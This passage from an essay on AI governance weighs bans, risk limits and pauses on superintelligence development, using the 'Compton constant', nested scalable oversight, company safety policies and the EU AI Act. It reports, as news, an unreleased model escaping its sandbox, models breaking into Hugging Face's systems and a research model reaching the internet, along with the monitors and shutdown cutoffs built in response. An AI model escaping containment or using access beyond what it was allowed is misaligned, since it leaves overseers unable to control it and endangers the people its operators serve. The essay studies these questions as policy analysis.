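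Under Aguirre's rule, developers would need a theory that explains why their system will behave well in situations they haven't tested. Until they had one, the rule would stop them as completely as a ban would. But they could end the restriction themselves by finding such a theory, which would give them a reason to pay for the research.

### Setting a number

Governments could instead allow a small chance of disaster. The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues provide part of what this would require in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They define the *Compton constant* as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, and name it after Arthur Compton, who had to decide how much risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable. (They give his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the one that Pearl Buck reported.)

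The paper is about *nested scalable oversight*, in which people supervise an AI system somewhat stronger than themselves, that system supervises a stronger one, and so on. Tegmark and colleagues hope to estimate the constant better by measuring how often supervision fails and how that rate changes as the gap in ability grows.

One number isn't enough if developers face the danger repeatedly. Suppose control can fail with probability *p* once in every period of length τ, and that any failure is permanent. The chance that people still have control after time *t* is then (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). With *p* at 1 percent, the chance of still having control after ten years depends heavily on how often developers run the risk:

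| How often control could fail | Occasions in ten years | Chance of keeping control |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 10 | 90% |
| Once a month | 120 | 30% |
| Once a week | 520 | 0.5% |

A regulator would therefore have to limit how often developers take the risk as well as how large it is each time.

The Compton constant is an estimate of the danger, so somebody still has to choose how much danger is acceptable. Even a limit of one in a million would be far looser than the one Adrian Kent calculated for particle colliders. Nobody could check whether an AI project met Kent's limit, because nobody can estimate the risk from AI that precisely.

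A published limit would still be better than vague promises, because critics could challenge the number. But any limit above zero departs from Jonas, because it allows a company to gamble with humanity's existence if the odds are good enough. A limit of zero would forbid everything, as Godard objects. Someone who follows Jonas could use the Compton constant as evidence that a danger is well grounded, but not to decide whether the gamble is worth taking.

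### What companies and regulators do now

Existing rules for AI companies are much looser than these proposals. A rule can *forbid* the wager, *bound* it by setting a point where work must stop, or only *manage* it by requiring care while work continues.

OpenAI has stopped work more than once. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to an incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework calls "Critical".

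OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs offline. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

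The company has also begun to work on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding success.) But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. It doesn't name a level of danger at which training must end for good. OpenAI therefore manages the wager rather than setting a bound on it, though it does so more strictly than it did a year earlier. Its pauses also came after something had gone wrong, whereas Jonas's rule concerns a failure that would leave nobody to order a pause.

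When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it said the policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to stop even if its rivals continued. It argued that the world might become less safe if careful developers paused and careless ones didn't. Anthropic now manages the wager by publishing safety goals and regular reports on risk.

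The European Union's AI Act, which has legal force, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Sanders-Casar bill would order a pause at the same figure. Under the Act, a developer whose model exceeds that figure has to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply and order them to withdraw a model from the market.

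The duty to mitigate only manages the risk, since it assumes that the work will continue. The power to withdraw a model is closer to a limit, but it may come too late. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and a superintelligence could escape then. Under a voluntary code that accompanies the Act, companies should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each company proposes its own criteria, so it helps set the limit that is supposed to stop it.

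### When only one company stops

Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise is the most common objection to acting alone. If one company stops and its rivals continue, humanity is still in danger and the most careful developer may have stopped building AI. OpenAI similarly argues that a lab can fall behind by holding back alone, and describes its own pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

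How much this matters depends on what the companies want. In the table below, 4 is the outcome a company likes best and 1 is the outcome it likes least.

| Outcome | A company that mainly fears the danger | A company that mainly wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies stop | 4 | 3 |
| It continues alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both continue | 2 | 2 |
| It stops alone | 1 | 1 |

Two companies that mainly fear the danger will both keep going if each expects the other to. But once both have stopped, neither has a reason to start again, so each needs only reliable evidence that the other has stopped. Companies that mainly want to win would each prefer to cheat on an agreement, so someone would also have to punish cheating.

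Some leaders say they belong in the first group. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too, and that Dario Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. They may not all mean it. If they do, the race continues because they don't trust one another, and inspectors could help reduce that distrust.

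Jonas addressed his imperative mainly to public policy, because a whole society's combined actions create the danger. From this point of view, the failure to coordinate is a reason to create measures that make coordination possible, such as inspections, treaties and penalties, rather than a reason to join in. A factory owner who admits that the town's factories are poisoning its river, and that closing one won't save it, has made a good case for a law covering all of them, but hasn't justified dumping waste until the law passes.

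This reply is less convincing if a rival is about to build something that will probably kill everyone and a safer system could prevent it. The careful company might then be attempting a rescue, which the most sensible reading of the prohibition allows if nothing safer would work. But a company can't know that nothing safer would work unless it has seriously tried to reach an agreement.

Scientists have managed something like this before. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until attendees at a conference in California agreed on safety rules the next year. Although the researchers had far less money at stake than AI companies do and the delay was short, they stopped before any accident and without waiting for a law.

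### Checking and enforcing a ban

A ban on large training runs is easier to check than a standard of safety. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they can't determine a system's goals by looking inside it. A typical AI chip from 2022 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so training with 10²⁵ operations would occupy about 3,000 of them for a little over three months. That many chips would be hard to hide in an office, but a company could fairly easily hide the training run among the hundreds of thousands of chips in a large data centre, so inspectors would need access to records of what the chips were doing.

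The limit would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a developer could reach the same ability after five years with about 3 × 10²³ operations, far below the bill's threshold. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit or test what systems can do. Marcus warns that measuring ability is complicated too, and that a vague standard would let authoritarian officials manipulate the rules.

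Since an American ban wouldn't bind a laboratory in China, the Sanders-Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Such agreements would have one practical advantage, because the most advanced chips come from a small number of factories and governments could track them more easily than software.

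A country might still refuse to cooperate. In his 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. If a nuclear war could end humanity, the prohibition also applies to a government that risks one to enforce the ban. The government could defend the strike only as a rescue, and would have to show that the data centre was the greater danger and that there was no safer way to shut it down.

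### The price of waiting

The greatest harm from delay is the loss of lives that a successful superintelligence might have saved. Jonas wouldn't let people weigh these lives against the risk of extinction, but he could consistently count them when deciding how to obey the rule. If two bans protect humanity equally well and one allows more medical research, governments should choose that one. Aguirre's proposal does well by this standard because it would let developers keep making narrow tools, such as a program that designs drugs but can't write software or act on its own.

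A halt could also leave computers less secure. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI can help people find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Defenders who had to wait for better models might miss this window. However, they could keep using existing models during a halt, and if the halt applied everywhere, attackers wouldn't get better models either.

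A pause can make the danger worse. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they could train a far stronger system as soon as it ends, skipping the smaller steps they might have learned from. A pause that covered only the most careful companies would give the others time to catch up. So whoever orders a pause should limit how many chips companies own as well as how they use them, and decide beforehand what evidence would end the pause.

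### What one company or engineer should do meanwhile

A company that accepted the prohibition would not take a step it believes to be a wager on humanity, even if its rivals did. It could still sell systems that pose no such danger and do safety research. A company can easily say that it would support a pause if everyone else paused. The offer would be more useful if the company specified which rivals would also have to stop, what limit would apply and which inspectors it would trust, because others could then hold it to the offer.

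OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds goes some way towards this. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one, starting with people's ability to monitor a model. OpenAI has also published figures on how well its models predict text, as a step towards a common measure of progress. But the proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass it.

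It is harder to say what the rule would require of a single engineer, whose work may make almost no difference by itself. Jonas's gradual catastrophe results from many such contributions, so their small size is no excuse. But not everyone at an AI company contributes to the wager. Research on detecting dangerous behaviour may reduce the danger, though it can also make managers more confident about going ahead. An engineer who is making the next model stronger, and believes that it could end humanity, does contribute, and the rule would require that person to change jobs within the company or leave it.

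Engineers can also speak publicly. Cerón Uribe endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill while working at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, also endorsed it and said that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Joseph Rotblat's departure didn't stop the atomic bomb project, but he left in wartime and couldn't discuss his reasons openly. Engineers at AI companies have more freedom and may have more influence. When Altman raised the idea of a joint pause in September 2026, former researchers had just issued public warnings and several employees had resigned.
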